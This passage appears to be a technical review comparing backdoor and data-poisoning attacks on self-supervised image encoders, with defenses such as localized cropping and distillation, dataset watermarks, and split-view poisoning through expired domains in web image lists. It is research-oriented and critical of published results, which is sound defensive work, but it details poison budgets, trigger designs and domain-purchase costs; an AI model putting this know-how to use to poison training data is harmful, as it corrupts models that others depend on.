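| MoCo v2 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
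| BYOL | 70.2 | 20.4 | 71.4 | 98.5 |
| SimSiam | 51.2 | 26.1 | 97.1 | 96.1 |
| SimCLR | 33.9 | 42.1 | 64.8 | 97.7 |

Noisy Alignment was the most successful of these attacks with every training method, but with BYOL it was barely ahead of the much simpler SSL-Backdoor. BLTO, whose trigger is designed by a neural network, beat both with BYOL, reaching 77.6% before the correction for its effect on clean encoders. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment reached 73–86%.

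The figures for the older attacks differ greatly from those in earlier papers. Saha and colleagues reported only 9.3% for SSL-Backdoor with MoCo v2. Chen and colleagues, who got a higher figure, trained for longer and rescaled the embeddings before classification, but they don't say whether this explains the increase. CorruptEncoder+ did much worse than in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which may be partly because its backdoor fades during training. In three trials that Chen and colleagues tracked, CorruptEncoder's success rate reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 passes through the data, then often fell. They suspect that the pressure to spread pictures apart slowly weakens the link between the trigger and the reference object.

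It is hard to tell how much of Noisy Alignment's lead comes from compression, because it also had far more images to work with. The paper describes the attacker's reference set as small, but in the experiments it was as large as the set of poisons. That was about 650 reference images on ImageNet-100, as many target-category pictures as SSL-Backdoor uses, and about 2,500 on CIFAR-10. When Chen and colleagues varied the numbers on CIFAR-10, success leveled off at around 1,000 reference images but only about 200 shadow images. A fair comparison with CorruptEncoder+ would give both attacks the same number of reference images.

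The reference images also work less well if they come from a different source than the pretraining collection. Chen and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet-100 but took the reference images from other collections. The attack success rate was 77–84% with pictures from other ImageNet categories, 52–59% with STL-10, and 43–50% with CIFAR-10. The downstream classifiers were also less accurate in most of these tests, so the change in reference images may not be the only cause of the lower success rates.

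The two papers that compared layouts reported opposite effects from mixing them. Liu and colleagues' attack worked on eight photos out of ten when they mixed all four layouts and on four to six with a single layout. They ran only ten trials per setting, so a few photos could account for the difference. Chen and colleagues' attack, Noisy Alignment, succeeded about 98% of the time with each fixed layout and 84.8% with a random mix. They still used the mix in their main tests because they expected it to generalize better.

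### Fewer pictures to collect, as many to insert

Composites can reduce the number of different target-category pictures the attacker has to find, but not the number of images that must get into the collection.

| Attack | Collection | Different target-category pictures | Poisons inserted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | about 650 | about 650 | 9–29% |
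| PoisonedEncoder with a trigger | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 500 | 96.5% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet100-A | 3 | 650 | 72–96% |
| CorruptEncoder+ (Pets) | ImageNet100-A | 8 | 650 | 93.6% |
| Noisy Alignment | ImageNet-100 | about 650 | about 650 | 65–97% |
| Noisy Alignment | CIFAR-10 | about 2,500 | about 2,500 | 73–86% |

The success rates come from different papers and downstream tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The first row uses Saha and colleagues' original figures.

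Needing only a few target-category images matters most for categories that are hard to find or recognize, such as structures in electron microscope images. An attacker might get three examples of a structure from a textbook, but would still have to cut the structure out of each image, which could be difficult if it has no clear outline. The attack would also depend on the later classifier recognizing those three examples.

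In a sense, CorruptEncoder still needs target-category pictures. All 650 poisoned images in its basic version show the target object, but the attacker uses many copies of three dogs instead of 650 different ones.

The number of poisons still has a large effect. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment's success rate was about 55% at a poison rate of 0.2%, 85% at 0.5% and 95% at 1%. Liu and colleagues tried PoisonedEncoder on the full ImageNet and report success in seven of ten trials. They kept the poison rate at 1%, so they used about 13,000 poisons to change how one photo was classified. They could make only 200 different composites from one photo, 50 reference images and four layouts, so each must have appeared about 65 times. Their test shows that the attack can work in a large collection, but not that a few hundred poisons would be enough.

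Liu and colleagues tried to detect the poisons by removing duplicates and then searching for tight clusters of similar pictures, since repeated objects might give the attack away. They missed nearly all the poisons when the attacker had first cropped the photo and reference images at random.

### Blocking the useful crops

Composites depend on one crop containing the object and the other containing the trigger, so the encoder's maker can stop them from working by changing how the training program crops pictures. Zhang and colleagues propose "localized cropping", in which the program takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region slightly, and takes the second crop from inside the enlarged region. The two crops then usually show the same part of the picture.

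Zhang and colleagues also tested distillation on clean pictures. The table shows how each defense affected CorruptEncoder's success rate on ImageNet100-B and the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures, both in percent.

| Defense | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 | 61.2 |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 10% | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 20% | 0.9 | 56.3 |
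| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 30% | 17.1 | 58.5 |
| Localized cropping, region enlarged by 50% | 84.1 | 61.0 |
| No random cropping | 2 | 31.1 |
| Distillation with clean pictures equal to 5% of the collection | 1.1 | 49.4 |
| Distillation with clean pictures equal to 20% of the collection | 1.0 | 58.7 |

Localized cropping stops the attack but lowers accuracy by about five points. A looser setting preserves accuracy but doesn't stop the attack. A company using localized cropping would lose this accuracy on every encoder it trains, whether or not anyone has poisoned the collection, and five points is a lot to lose for protection against an attack that may never happen. Zhang and colleagues don't report how localized cropping affects SSL-Backdoor. It could even help that attack, since Saha and colleagues' backdoor worked when both crops contained the patch, and this is more likely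 when the crops are close together.

Distillation with the larger clean set lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points, but it requires roughly 26,000 pictures known to be clean. With 5%, or about 6,500 pictures, the loss is nearly 12 points. Chen and colleagues report that distillation also brought the success rate of Noisy Alignment below 1%, again with a marked loss of accuracy. They also tried a cruder change to the crops, requiring each one to cover at least 80% of the picture. This cut the success rate from 82.3% to 0.5%, but accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%, a far larger loss than with localized cropping.

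Searching for poisons before training works less well on composites than on simple patches. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Tejankar and colleagues' PatchSearch found 84% of SSL-Backdoor's poisons but only 37% of CorruptEncoder's. When they replaced the patch with a large, faint pattern, PatchSearch found fewer than 3%, and the attack still succeeded 72% of the time. Against Noisy Alignment with MoCo v2, PatchSearch threw out 38,710 pictures, nearly a third of the collection, but caught less than half of the poisons. Chen and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded 61% of the time.

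A defender can also leave the encoder as it is and check each picture submitted for classification. *DEFUSE*, a 2026 method by Chen and colleagues, uses an image generator trained to redraw a picture from its embedding alone. If the encoder has embedded a panda with a trigger among the dogs, the generator tends to draw a dog or something meaningless. A second encoder, such as DINOv2, then compares the drawing with the original, and a poor match marks the picture as suspicious. This avoids the loss of accuracy from changing the crops, but the defender has to run an image generator on every picture.

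## Repeat tests when the target category is already in the collection

Any large web collection holds many clean pictures of common things, so someone who posts 650 poisoned images to plant a dog backdoor may be adding them to millions of ordinary dog photos. Those photos could weaken the attack, because they train the encoder on dogs without the trigger. They could also help it, because an encoder trained on many dog photos tends to place dogs close together, which makes it easier for a later classifier to recognize the dogs that the attacker used.

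In May 2026, Dai and colleagues reported that clean pictures of the target category defeated two published attacks. Several other experiments, including those by the attacks' inventors, suggest the opposite.

### Six attacks with trucks as the target

Dai and colleagues ran the same test on six attacks to find ones that dataset owners could reuse as watermarks. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 600 passes with four training methods, using trucks as the target category and a poison rate of 1%. Trucks make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the encoders saw roughly nine or ten clean trucks for every poisoned image. The team then tested four of the attacks on ImageNet-100. The table shows the attack success rates, for which chance is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet-100.

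| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% (MoCo v2) to 39% (BYOL) | near chance |
| CTRL | 98% (SimCLR), 93% (SimSiam), 66% (BYOL), 10% (MoCo v2) | near chance |
| BLTO | 91–93% | about 10 points lower |
| Noisy Alignment | 88% or more | 85% (MoCo v2), close to 100% (the others) |
| PoisonedEncoder | no better than chance | not tested |
| CorruptEncoder | about 10% | not tested |

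PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, which both combine a few target-category pictures with other images, failed with all four training methods. Dai and colleagues think these attacks only work if the collection has no pictures of the target category, because the encoder can then tie the category to the trigger alone. They argue that when the target category was trucks, which were already in the collection, the many clean truck pictures interfered with that link. They considered this problem inherent to the two attacks and left both attacks out of the ImageNet-100 tests.

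The obvious check would be to remove the clean trucks and train again, but the paper doesn't report this experiment. Elsewhere it gives a different reason for the same failures, which is that both attacks depend on knowing the downstream task.

### Attacks that worked despite the trucks

CTRL, which puts a faint ripple on target-category pictures, succeeded 98% of the time with SimCLR despite the clean trucks, so the trucks probably aren't why it failed with MoCo v2. Blurring is a more likely cause than the one Dai and colleagues suspect, which is the way MoCo v2 trains its encoder. In their paper on Noisy Alignment, Chen and colleagues found that CTRL succeeded 11% of the time with MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 when the training program blurred its crops, and 40% when it didn't.

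Noisy Alignment is harder to reconcile with the explanation because its poisons are built almost exactly like those of PoisonedEncoder's backdoor version. If thousands of clean truck images can break the link between trigger and category in one attack, it is hard to see why they would not break it in the other.

BLTO's trigger works on most pictures even with unpoisoned CIFAR-10 encoders, and Dai and colleagues don't subtract this baseline from BLTO's high success rate, so that rate doesn't help settle the question.

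Clean trucks could interfere in at least one way. SimCLR and MoCo v2 push different pictures apart, so they push pictures with the trigger away from clean trucks. This effect should be stronger on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100, because a batch of 512 pictures would include about 51 trucks on CIFAR-10 but only about five pictures from a given ImageNet-100 category. But BYOL and SimSiam don't push pictures apart, and PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder failed with them too.

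### What the inventors of the two attacks found

Zhang and colleagues tested their CorruptEncoder attack with and without the target category in the pretraining collection. It succeeded 96.2% of the time when the classifier used the same 100 categories as the collection, and 89.9% of the time when the classifier used 100 different ones. For PoisonedEncoder, the rates were 76.7% and 53.2%. Clean pictures of the target category therefore did not prevent either attack. If they had, the success rates with the same categories should have been close to 1%.

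The higher rates don't prove that clean pictures help, because the two tests also used different breeds of dog as the target. The choice of collection also affects the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues kept the second test's target but pretrained on another set of 100 ImageNet categories, CorruptEncoder's success rate rose from 89.9% to 96.9%.

PoisonedEncoder's own backdoor test contradicts the 2026 result more directly, because it also used CIFAR-10 and a poison rate of 1%. Liu and colleagues targeted the airplane category, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, as the truck category does. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time.

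Another experiment by Liu and colleagues compares target categories that are in the collection with one that isn't, although they didn't design it for that. They attacked individual STL-10 photos through encoders trained on CIFAR-10. The two collections share nine of their ten categories, but STL-10 has monkeys where CIFAR-10 has frogs. If clean pictures of the target category interfered with the attack, "monkey" should have been the easiest target. Instead, it was the second hardest, after "dog". CIFAR-10 has as many pictures of dogs as of trucks, so the number of clean pictures doesn't explain why "dog" was the harder target of those two.

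The downstream classifier does poorly on ordinary pictures of monkeys and dogs, which explains these results better than the presence of clean pictures does. Clean pictures might even help an attacker here by giving the encoder a chance to learn what the category looks like, though the dog results show that this doesn't always happen.

Clean examples of the target category seem to help the attack when the encoder learns from pictures with captions. Zhang and colleagues reran an attack by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis that pairs trigger-carrying pictures with captions naming the target category. It succeeded 94% of the time for street signs and 96% for ski masks, but almost never for Rottweilers, Komondors or lorikeets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it failed because the collection had few captioned pictures of those animals, so the encoder never learned to connect their names with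 their appearance. Unlabeled collections have no names to learn, so the comparison is loose.

### Three very different results for CorruptEncoder

Chen and colleagues also ran a test on ImageNet-100 with CorruptEncoder+, an improved version of CorruptEncoder that adds target-category pictures to the poisons. Its success rates were 20–55%, far above chance but well below the basic version's 96.2%. The next table compares the three tests.

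| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | basic | improved | basic |
| Collection | ImageNet100-A | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 |
| Poison rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Clean target-category pictures per poison | about 2 | about 2 | about 10 |
| Passes through the collection | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Attack success rate | 96.2% | 20–55% | about 10% |
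| Chance rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Clean pictures can't explain the gap between the first two columns, because both collections had about the same number of them per poison. Part of the gap comes from the training methods. The two lowest rates, 20% and 26%, came from BYOL and SimSiam, which Zhang and colleagues hadn't tried. But with MoCo v2, which both groups used, the rate was still only 55%.

Longer training may explain some of the remaining difference, since Chen and colleagues often saw this backdoor fade in later passes. Their rescaling of the embeddings could also matter, but they don't report how much either change contributed. The reference images are a less likely cause, since Chen and colleagues used the ones Zhang and colleagues published.

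Fading does not explain the failure on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues describe CorruptEncoder's success rate as staying around 10%, whereas a backdoor that fades would first have raised it. A shortage of poisons is also an unlikely cause, because the poison rate was twice that of the other two tests. Several other causes remain possible.

- **Picture size.** CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves little detail in a truck cut out along its outline. Small pictures don't rule out composites in general, however. Liu and colleagues shrank each of theirs to 32 × 32 pixels, so the two pictures in it got half that area each, and the attack still worked.
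- **Reference images.** Dai and colleagues don't say how many they used. If there were only a few, unrepresentative trucks among them could be enough to ruin the attack.
- **The classifier.** Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 10% of the labeled pictures. Dai and colleagues say that they judged the attacks at the level of the encoder, before any downstream classifier, but not how they turned embeddings into categories. A common shortcut is to give each picture the category of its nearest labeled neighbors. This could miss a backdoor that moves the trigger near three unusual trucks, even if a linear classifier would call that whole region "truck".
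- **The number of clean pictures.** There were about five times as many per poison as in the ImageNet tests. Interference that is harmless at two clean pictures per poison might matter at ten, although PoisonedEncoder's success with airplanes makes this less plausible.

PoisonedEncoder's failure could have a simpler cause. Dai and colleagues describe only its original version, in which the attacker chooses particular photos and uses no trigger. If they ran that version, it should not have affected other test pictures, and its success rate should have been at chance level with or without clean truck images in the collection.

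### SSL-Backdoor at 9%, 51% and chance

Results vary just as much across repeat tests of SSL-Backdoor, an attack that pastes a patch on target-category pictures. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues reported an average success rate of 9.3%, Chen and colleagues measured 50.9%, and Dai and colleagues found almost no effect.

The first two tests both used about 650 poisons, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels and a collection in which half of the target category was clean. The supply of clean pictures therefore doesn't explain why one rate is more than five times the other. The choice of target doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. In the original test, the rate for individual targets ranged from 2% for pickup trucks to 30% for tabby cats, so even the highest of the ten rates was far below 50.9%. Training the classifier on more labels raised the average only slightly.

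The longer training and the rescaled embeddings are again the most visible differences. Zhang and colleagues, who kept the original 200 passes, got 5.5% with a different target, which is within the original range. Whatever caused the higher rate mattered more than the clean pictures did, since Saha and colleagues had reached only 34% with no clean pictures of the target category.

Dai and colleagues attribute their near-zero result to the size of the patch, which they kept the same for both collections. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 picture. Any patch that fits inside a CIFAR-10 picture would cover at most 2% of a picture that size, and the 8 × 8 patch that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would cover about 0.1%. Patch size seems enough to explain the result without any effect from clean pictures.

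Their ImageNet-100 encoders were also weak. The clean MoCo v2 encoder reached 37% accuracy with a classifier trained on a fifth of the collection's labels, compared with 62% for Saha and colleagues, who used a tenth. A trigger is harder to associate with the target category when the encoder separates categories poorly. But Noisy Alignment succeeded about 85% of the time with MoCo v2 in the same series of tests, so weak encoders can be backdoored.

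### How many target-category pictures the attacker needs

An attacker doesn't seem to need a category that is missing from the collection. Several attacks worked with about ten clean pictures per poison, and the two reported failures have other plausible causes. However, a common category on the web would have a much higher ratio than any of these experiments tested. If a collection has a million dog photos, for example, adding 650 poisons would leave about 1,500 clean pictures per poison.

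Clean target-category pictures in the collection also don't replace the ones the attacker adds. CTRL, SSL-Backdoor and the composite attacks all included target-category pictures in their poisons, even when the collection already had thousands of others.

The repeat tests cast doubt on whether a few pictures are enough. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CorruptEncoder's three reference images did far better than 650 different target-category pictures with a patch. Chen and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for CorruptEncoder+ with MoCo v2 and SimCLR, and the 650 pictures did far better with BYOL and SimSiam. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train the encoder therefore can't count on a handful of pictures to work as well as several hundred.

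## Knowing which categories a later classifier will use

A developer may build a classifier on an encoder months or years after the encoder was trained. The attacker has to choose a target category long before that, often without knowing what the classifier will be for, and can't change the poisoned images afterward. The attack can still work after a wrong guess, because the classifier may have a category similar to the target.

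### Exact matches, near matches and broad labels

Suppose an attacker has tied a trigger to Rottweilers. The attacker would benefit from knowing whether the later classifier has a Rottweiler category or a similar one, and how finely it divides dogs. A breed classifier that includes Rottweilers can output the label the attacker planned. One that has Dobermans but not Rottweilers may output "Doberman", since encoders place similar breeds close together. A classifier that only distinguishes dogs, cats and horses makes the attack easier, because any wrong breed the trigger might otherwise produce counts as "dog".

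Labels can also split the target category. If a veterinary classifier sorts dogs into healthy and sick, both groups include Rottweilers, so moving a picture toward Rottweilers doesn't determine which label it gets.

The attacker doesn't need to know the rest of the classifier's categories. Zhang and colleagues used CorruptEncoder, which pastes a few target-category objects into other pictures, to tie a trigger to the African hunting dog. They then built classifiers for three tasks drawn at random from ImageNet, all of which included that dog. The same poisoned encoder gave success rates of 90%, 93% and 90%. (The paper's text and table differ by about a point on one of these.)

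This test was easier than a real attack in one respect. Zhang and colleagues took their reference images from the test set of a downstream task, and all three tasks used ImageNet photos. An attacker who doesn't know the task would have to find reference images elsewhere, and those might look quite different from the pictures the classifier learns from.

### When the target category is missing

Li and colleagues tested CTRL, their attack that uses a faint color ripple as its trigger, on a classifier with different categories from the pretraining collection. They trained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 pictures and a classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy was 55.7% on clean pictures and 20.5% on pictures with the trigger. They measured lost accuracy because the attack success rate has no meaning when the target category isn't among the possible answers.

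The errors tended to fall in categories similar to the target. When the target was "truck", for example, the classifier often answered "bus", "pickup truck" or "train". That example must come from the reverse experiment, which used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, because "truck" is a CIFAR-10 category and the other three are in CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues don't say how many of the errors went to each category.

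The drop in accuracy can't tell us how much control the attacker had. Suppose that the trigger sends a share q of the pictures to a single category and leaves the classifier as accurate as before on the rest. A tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures really belong to that category, so

$$0.1\,q + 0.557\,(1-q) = 0.205$$

which gives q = 77%. But if the trigger instead made the classifier guess at random on 77% of the pictures, a tenth of those guesses would be right and the accuracy would be the same. The measured drop therefore fits both a strong backdoor and plain confusion.

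This trigger does seem to confuse models without creating a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues tested CTRL on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2 for their paper on Noisy Alignment, accuracy fell from 82.3% on clean pictures to 63.7% on triggered ones, but the attack success rate was close to chance.

Whether such errors are useful depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get a picture of a weapon past an automatic filter may accept any wrong answer. One who needs the answer "truck" might settle for "pickup truck" but probably not for "train", and can't tell in advance which of them the classifier will output.

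### A separate trigger for each category

An attacker who can't predict the task could give each of several categories its own trigger. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker can try the triggers one by one and keep any that work.

CorruptEncoder's design allows an attacker to choose several targets at once. Zhang and colleagues attacked three categories of one task at the same time, and in another test they attacked three tasks, each with its own target category. They report that both attacks succeeded, but they show the success rates only in a chart and don't say whether they used more than their usual 650 poisoned images.

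Chen and colleagues tested Noisy Alignment on ImageNet-100 with different numbers of categories. For each number, they tried two sets of mostly unrelated categories, such as pickup truck, Chihuahua, vacuum cleaner and bookcase. They used about 650 poisoned images per category, half the category's size, so the total grows in proportion to the number of categories.

| Categories attacked at once | Poisons | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
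|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 650 | 0.5% | 97.1% |
| 2 | about 1,300 | 1% | 97.4%, 98.3% |
| 3 | about 1,950 | 1.5% | 96.7%, 96.5% |
| 4 | about 2,600 | 2% | 94.3%, 92.7% |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 66%. Chen and colleagues attribute the small decline in success to the encoder having to learn more associations with the same capacity. The categories also changed from row to row, so some of the decline may come from harder targets. All these encoders were trained with SimSiam, the method on which Noisy Alignment does best. Nobody seems to have tested four categories with the other three methods.

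Covering all 100 categories of ImageNet-100 at 650 poisons each would take 65,000 poisons, half the number of clean pictures in the collection. On the web, the number required would depend on whether each category needs a fixed number of poisons or a fixed share of the whole collection. If 650 per category were still enough, an attacker could cover 1,000 categories with 650,000 poisons, about 0.04% of a collection the size of DINOv3's. If each category needed 0.5% of the whole collection, the poisons for 200 categories would make up all of it.

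Each added category also needs its own reference images, whether the hundreds that Chen and colleagues used or CorruptEncoder's three hand-cut objects.

An attacker with a limited number of poisons can still benefit from spreading them over several categories. At the success rates that Noisy Alignment reached with MoCo v2, an attacker with 1,300 poisons could target one category with 95% success, two with 85% each or five with 55% each. Suppose every category has the same small chance p of being in the victim's classifier. If the triggers don't interfere with each other, the expected success is 0.95p with one category, 1.7p with two and 2.75p with five. Spreading the poisons only helps an attacker who would accept any of the chosen categories as the classifier's output.

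### What dataset owners can do without knowing the task

Dataset owners face the same uncertainty when they try to protect their data. Dai and colleagues propose that owners add poisoned pictures to a dataset as a hidden watermark before publishing it. If a company later trains an encoder on the dataset without permission, the owner can show this by testing how the encoder responds to the trigger. Dai and colleagues argue that an owner can't foresee the downstream tasks or assume that any of them will include a particular category. They reject PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder as watermarks partly for this reason.

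Their test doesn't require the encoder to connect the trigger to the right category. The owner takes n pictures from various categories other than the target, runs them through the suspect encoder, and calculates the average similarity of all pairs of embeddings:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

Here xᵢ is the embedding of picture i. The owner then adds the trigger to the same pictures and recalculates the average as S′. If the encoder has learned the trigger, it should place the triggered pictures close together whatever they show, and the difference Δ = S′ − S should be large.

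The next table shows Dai and colleagues' results for MoCo v2 encoders. For comparison, they tested the same triggers on encoders trained on clean pictures from three other collections.

| Attack used as watermark | Attack success rate on CIFAR-10 | Δ, encoder trained on marked CIFAR-10 | Δ, encoders trained on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% | 0.054 | 0.022 to 0.024 |
| CTRL | 10% | 0.007 | 0.000 to 0.011 |
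| BLTO | 91–93% | 0.074 | 0.008 to 0.028 |
| Noisy Alignment | at least 88% | 0.136 | −0.020 to 0.041 |

SSL-Backdoor's patch produced the target category barely more often than chance, but it still drew the pictures together about twice as much as in the comparison encoders. CTRL's ripple had no such effect, and neither trigger did on ImageNet-100. Dai and colleagues' general statement that triggered pictures cluster regardless of their content seems to hold only when the encoder has learned to detect the trigger.

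The comparison does not include an encoder trained on unmarked CIFAR-10 pictures. This omission matters most for BLTO, because its trigger moves pictures toward the target category even with an unpoisoned encoder. An owner who relied on BLTO might wrongly accuse someone who had trained on a clean copy of CIFAR-10.

### Using the cluster without a chosen category

An attacker could also use the clustering. If all triggered pictures land close together, a classifier will probably assign them the same category, whatever categories it uses. The attacker could submit one to find out which category that is, much as Wang and colleagues' no-label attacker learns the category only afterward.

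How reliable this is depends on where the cluster lies. Let v be the center of the cluster, r the greatest distance of any triggered picture from it, and a the category that a linear classifier picks at the center. Let w_a and w_b be the classifier's weights for categories a and b. Every picture in the cluster is certain to get the answer a if, for each other category b,

$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot v > r\,\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$$

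The distance from the cluster to any border between category a and another category must be greater than the cluster's width. This is easier to achieve with a few broad categories than with many narrow ones, because narrow categories have more borders in the same space.

Dai and colleagues also calculated Δ from the classifier's answers alone, with S as the fraction of picture pairs that get the same answer. In their ImageNet-100 tests, Noisy Alignment almost always succeeded with three of the four training methods, so nearly all triggered pictures should get the same answer there. Δ should then be close to 1, but the paper reports values of 0.01 or less. Part of this gap might exist because the success rates describe the encoder before any downstream training, while the answers come from a downstream classifier. Until the gap is explained, these results are weak evidence that clustered pictures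 get the same answer.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the watermark survives a change of task. They retrained their CIFAR-10 encoders on labeled pictures from STL-10 or ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. With Noisy Alignment, Δ was still 0.28–0.83 when they calculated it from the classifier's category probabilities. But their target was "truck", and both new tasks include trucks (garbage trucks in ImageNette), so we still don't know what happens when the new task has nothing like the target.

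Some uses of an encoder involve no categories. For example, a website might compare embeddings to find copies of a picture. A trigger that gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings could make the website mistake a picture of a panda for a copy of a picture of a bus, and the attacker wouldn't need to know where in the embedding space the two pictures were.

### Attacking every category through labels

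Attackers who poison labeled training sets can target far more categories with far fewer poisoned images. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any of ImageNet-1k's 1,000 categories as the classifier's output when submitting a picture. It poisons 0.15% of the training data, or roughly 2,000 pictures, about two per category. According to the paper, most earlier attacks needed to poison more than 0.1% of the dataset to target a single category, so combining 1,000 of them would have required poisoning the whole dataset.

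Each category has so few poisons that the model must apply what it learns from one category's poisons to the others. The attack uses CLIP, which places pictures and category names in the same embedding space. This presumably lets similar categories have similar triggers. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a newer version, which uses a network that models how categories relate and designs a pattern for each one that people can't see. It reaches success rates of up to 91.3% at a poison rate of 0.16%.

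These attackers need a labeled training set and must know the full list of categories in advance. An unlabeled collection has no labels to tie the triggers to, so the low effort per category in these attacks is weak evidence of how much effort an attacker would need to cover 1,000 categories in such a collection.

### Choosing a picture instead of a category

The attack that Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, describe needs neither poisons nor a category. The attacker downloads a public encoder and picks any picture, called the threat image. A small network, the generator, then learns to add faint noise to other pictures so that the encoder treats them like the threat image. Its training minimizes

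$$2\,\lVert E(x + G(x)) - E(x_t) \rVert + \lVert G(x) \rVert$$

where E is the encoder, G the generator, x an ordinary picture and x_t the threat image. The first part moves the two embeddings together and the second keeps the noise faint. Any classifier built on the encoder should then give the altered picture the same answer as the threat image, even if the attacker has never seen its categories.

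Lei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 encoders trained in ten ways. They trained the generator on one of three image collections and the classifier on the same one or another, for nine combinations. In eight of them, the classifier gave the altered images the same label as the threat image 89–100% of the time on average. The rate was 61% when the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier sorted ten kinds of animals. The attack also worked on image search, which has no categories to guess.

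Success here means only that the classifier gives an altered picture the same label as the threat image. If the threat image shows a Rottweiler and the classifier sorts vehicles, it may label all the altered pictures as the same vehicle, but the attacker didn't choose which one. An attacker who wants a particular label still has to find a picture that the classifier labels that way.

The trigger is also less convenient for the attacker than a poisoner's colored patch, which works on any picture and could be printed on a sticker. The generator has to compute different noise for every picture. When Lei and colleagues used one fixed noise pattern for all pictures, average success fell from almost 100% to 35%, 76% and 9% on the three downstream tasks.

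A company that keeps its encoder private is harder to attack in this way. Lei and colleagues tested generators on encoders other than the ones they were made for. Average success was 56–81%, depending on the original encoder, but individual results ranged from 4% to nearly 100%. All these encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, so a private encoder trained on a different collection would probably be harder to attack.

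## Replacing listed images through expired web domains

Most experiments on encoder backdoors start with poisoned images already in the collection. One way an attacker can add them is through the many public datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists more than five billion addresses, most with a caption from the page where the image appeared. Storing the images would take several hundred terabytes, and republishing them could raise copyright and privacy problems, so users download them from the original websites, often years after the makers of the list did.

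By the time someone downloads a listed image, the website may return a different picture at the same address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call deliberately exploiting this "split-view poisoning", because the list's makers and its later users see different pictures. They studied a simple form that uses expired domains. A website's owner only leases its domain name. If the owner stops paying, someone else can take over the name and choose what every address under it returns. The new owner doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because all later downloads get the new pictures.

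### How much of each list was for sale

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centers. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it. They calculated what share of each dataset's images someone could control for $1,000, leaving out domains that speculators already held. They later added three datasets from 2023.

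The table gives their results, with shares converted to numbers of images. The last column is the lowest number of complete downloads per month that their measurements support.

| Dataset | Year | Addresses (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% (6.7 million) | 0.01% (232,000) | 7 |
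| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% (12.5 million) | 0.02% (453,000) | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% (4.7 million) | 0.02% (254,000) | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% (11.3 million) | 0.10% (747,000) | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% (2.9 million) | 0.05% (204,000) | 10 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% (525,000) | 0.01% (38,000) | – |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% (318,000) | 0.01% (35,000) | – |
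| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% (662,000) | 0.02% (55,000) | – |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% (143,000) | 0.12% (14,000) | – |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% (34,000) | 0.08% (2,600) | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% (96,000) | 0.17% (4,400) | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% (4,500) | 0.61% (610) | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% (3,900) | 0.32% (190) | 15 |

The image counts are rough because the shares for $1,000 are rounded minimums. The paper's text gives the range of these shares as 0.02–0.79%, which doesn't match its table. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to replace 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

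Older lists tend to have more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could buy control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

To count downloads, the team bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged requests for a year, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains and made few unrelated requests. This rule reduced the count for CC3M from 2,401 visitors a month to 64. They estimate that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in all. The true number is probably higher for the largest lists, because people often download subsets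 of them, which the count misses.

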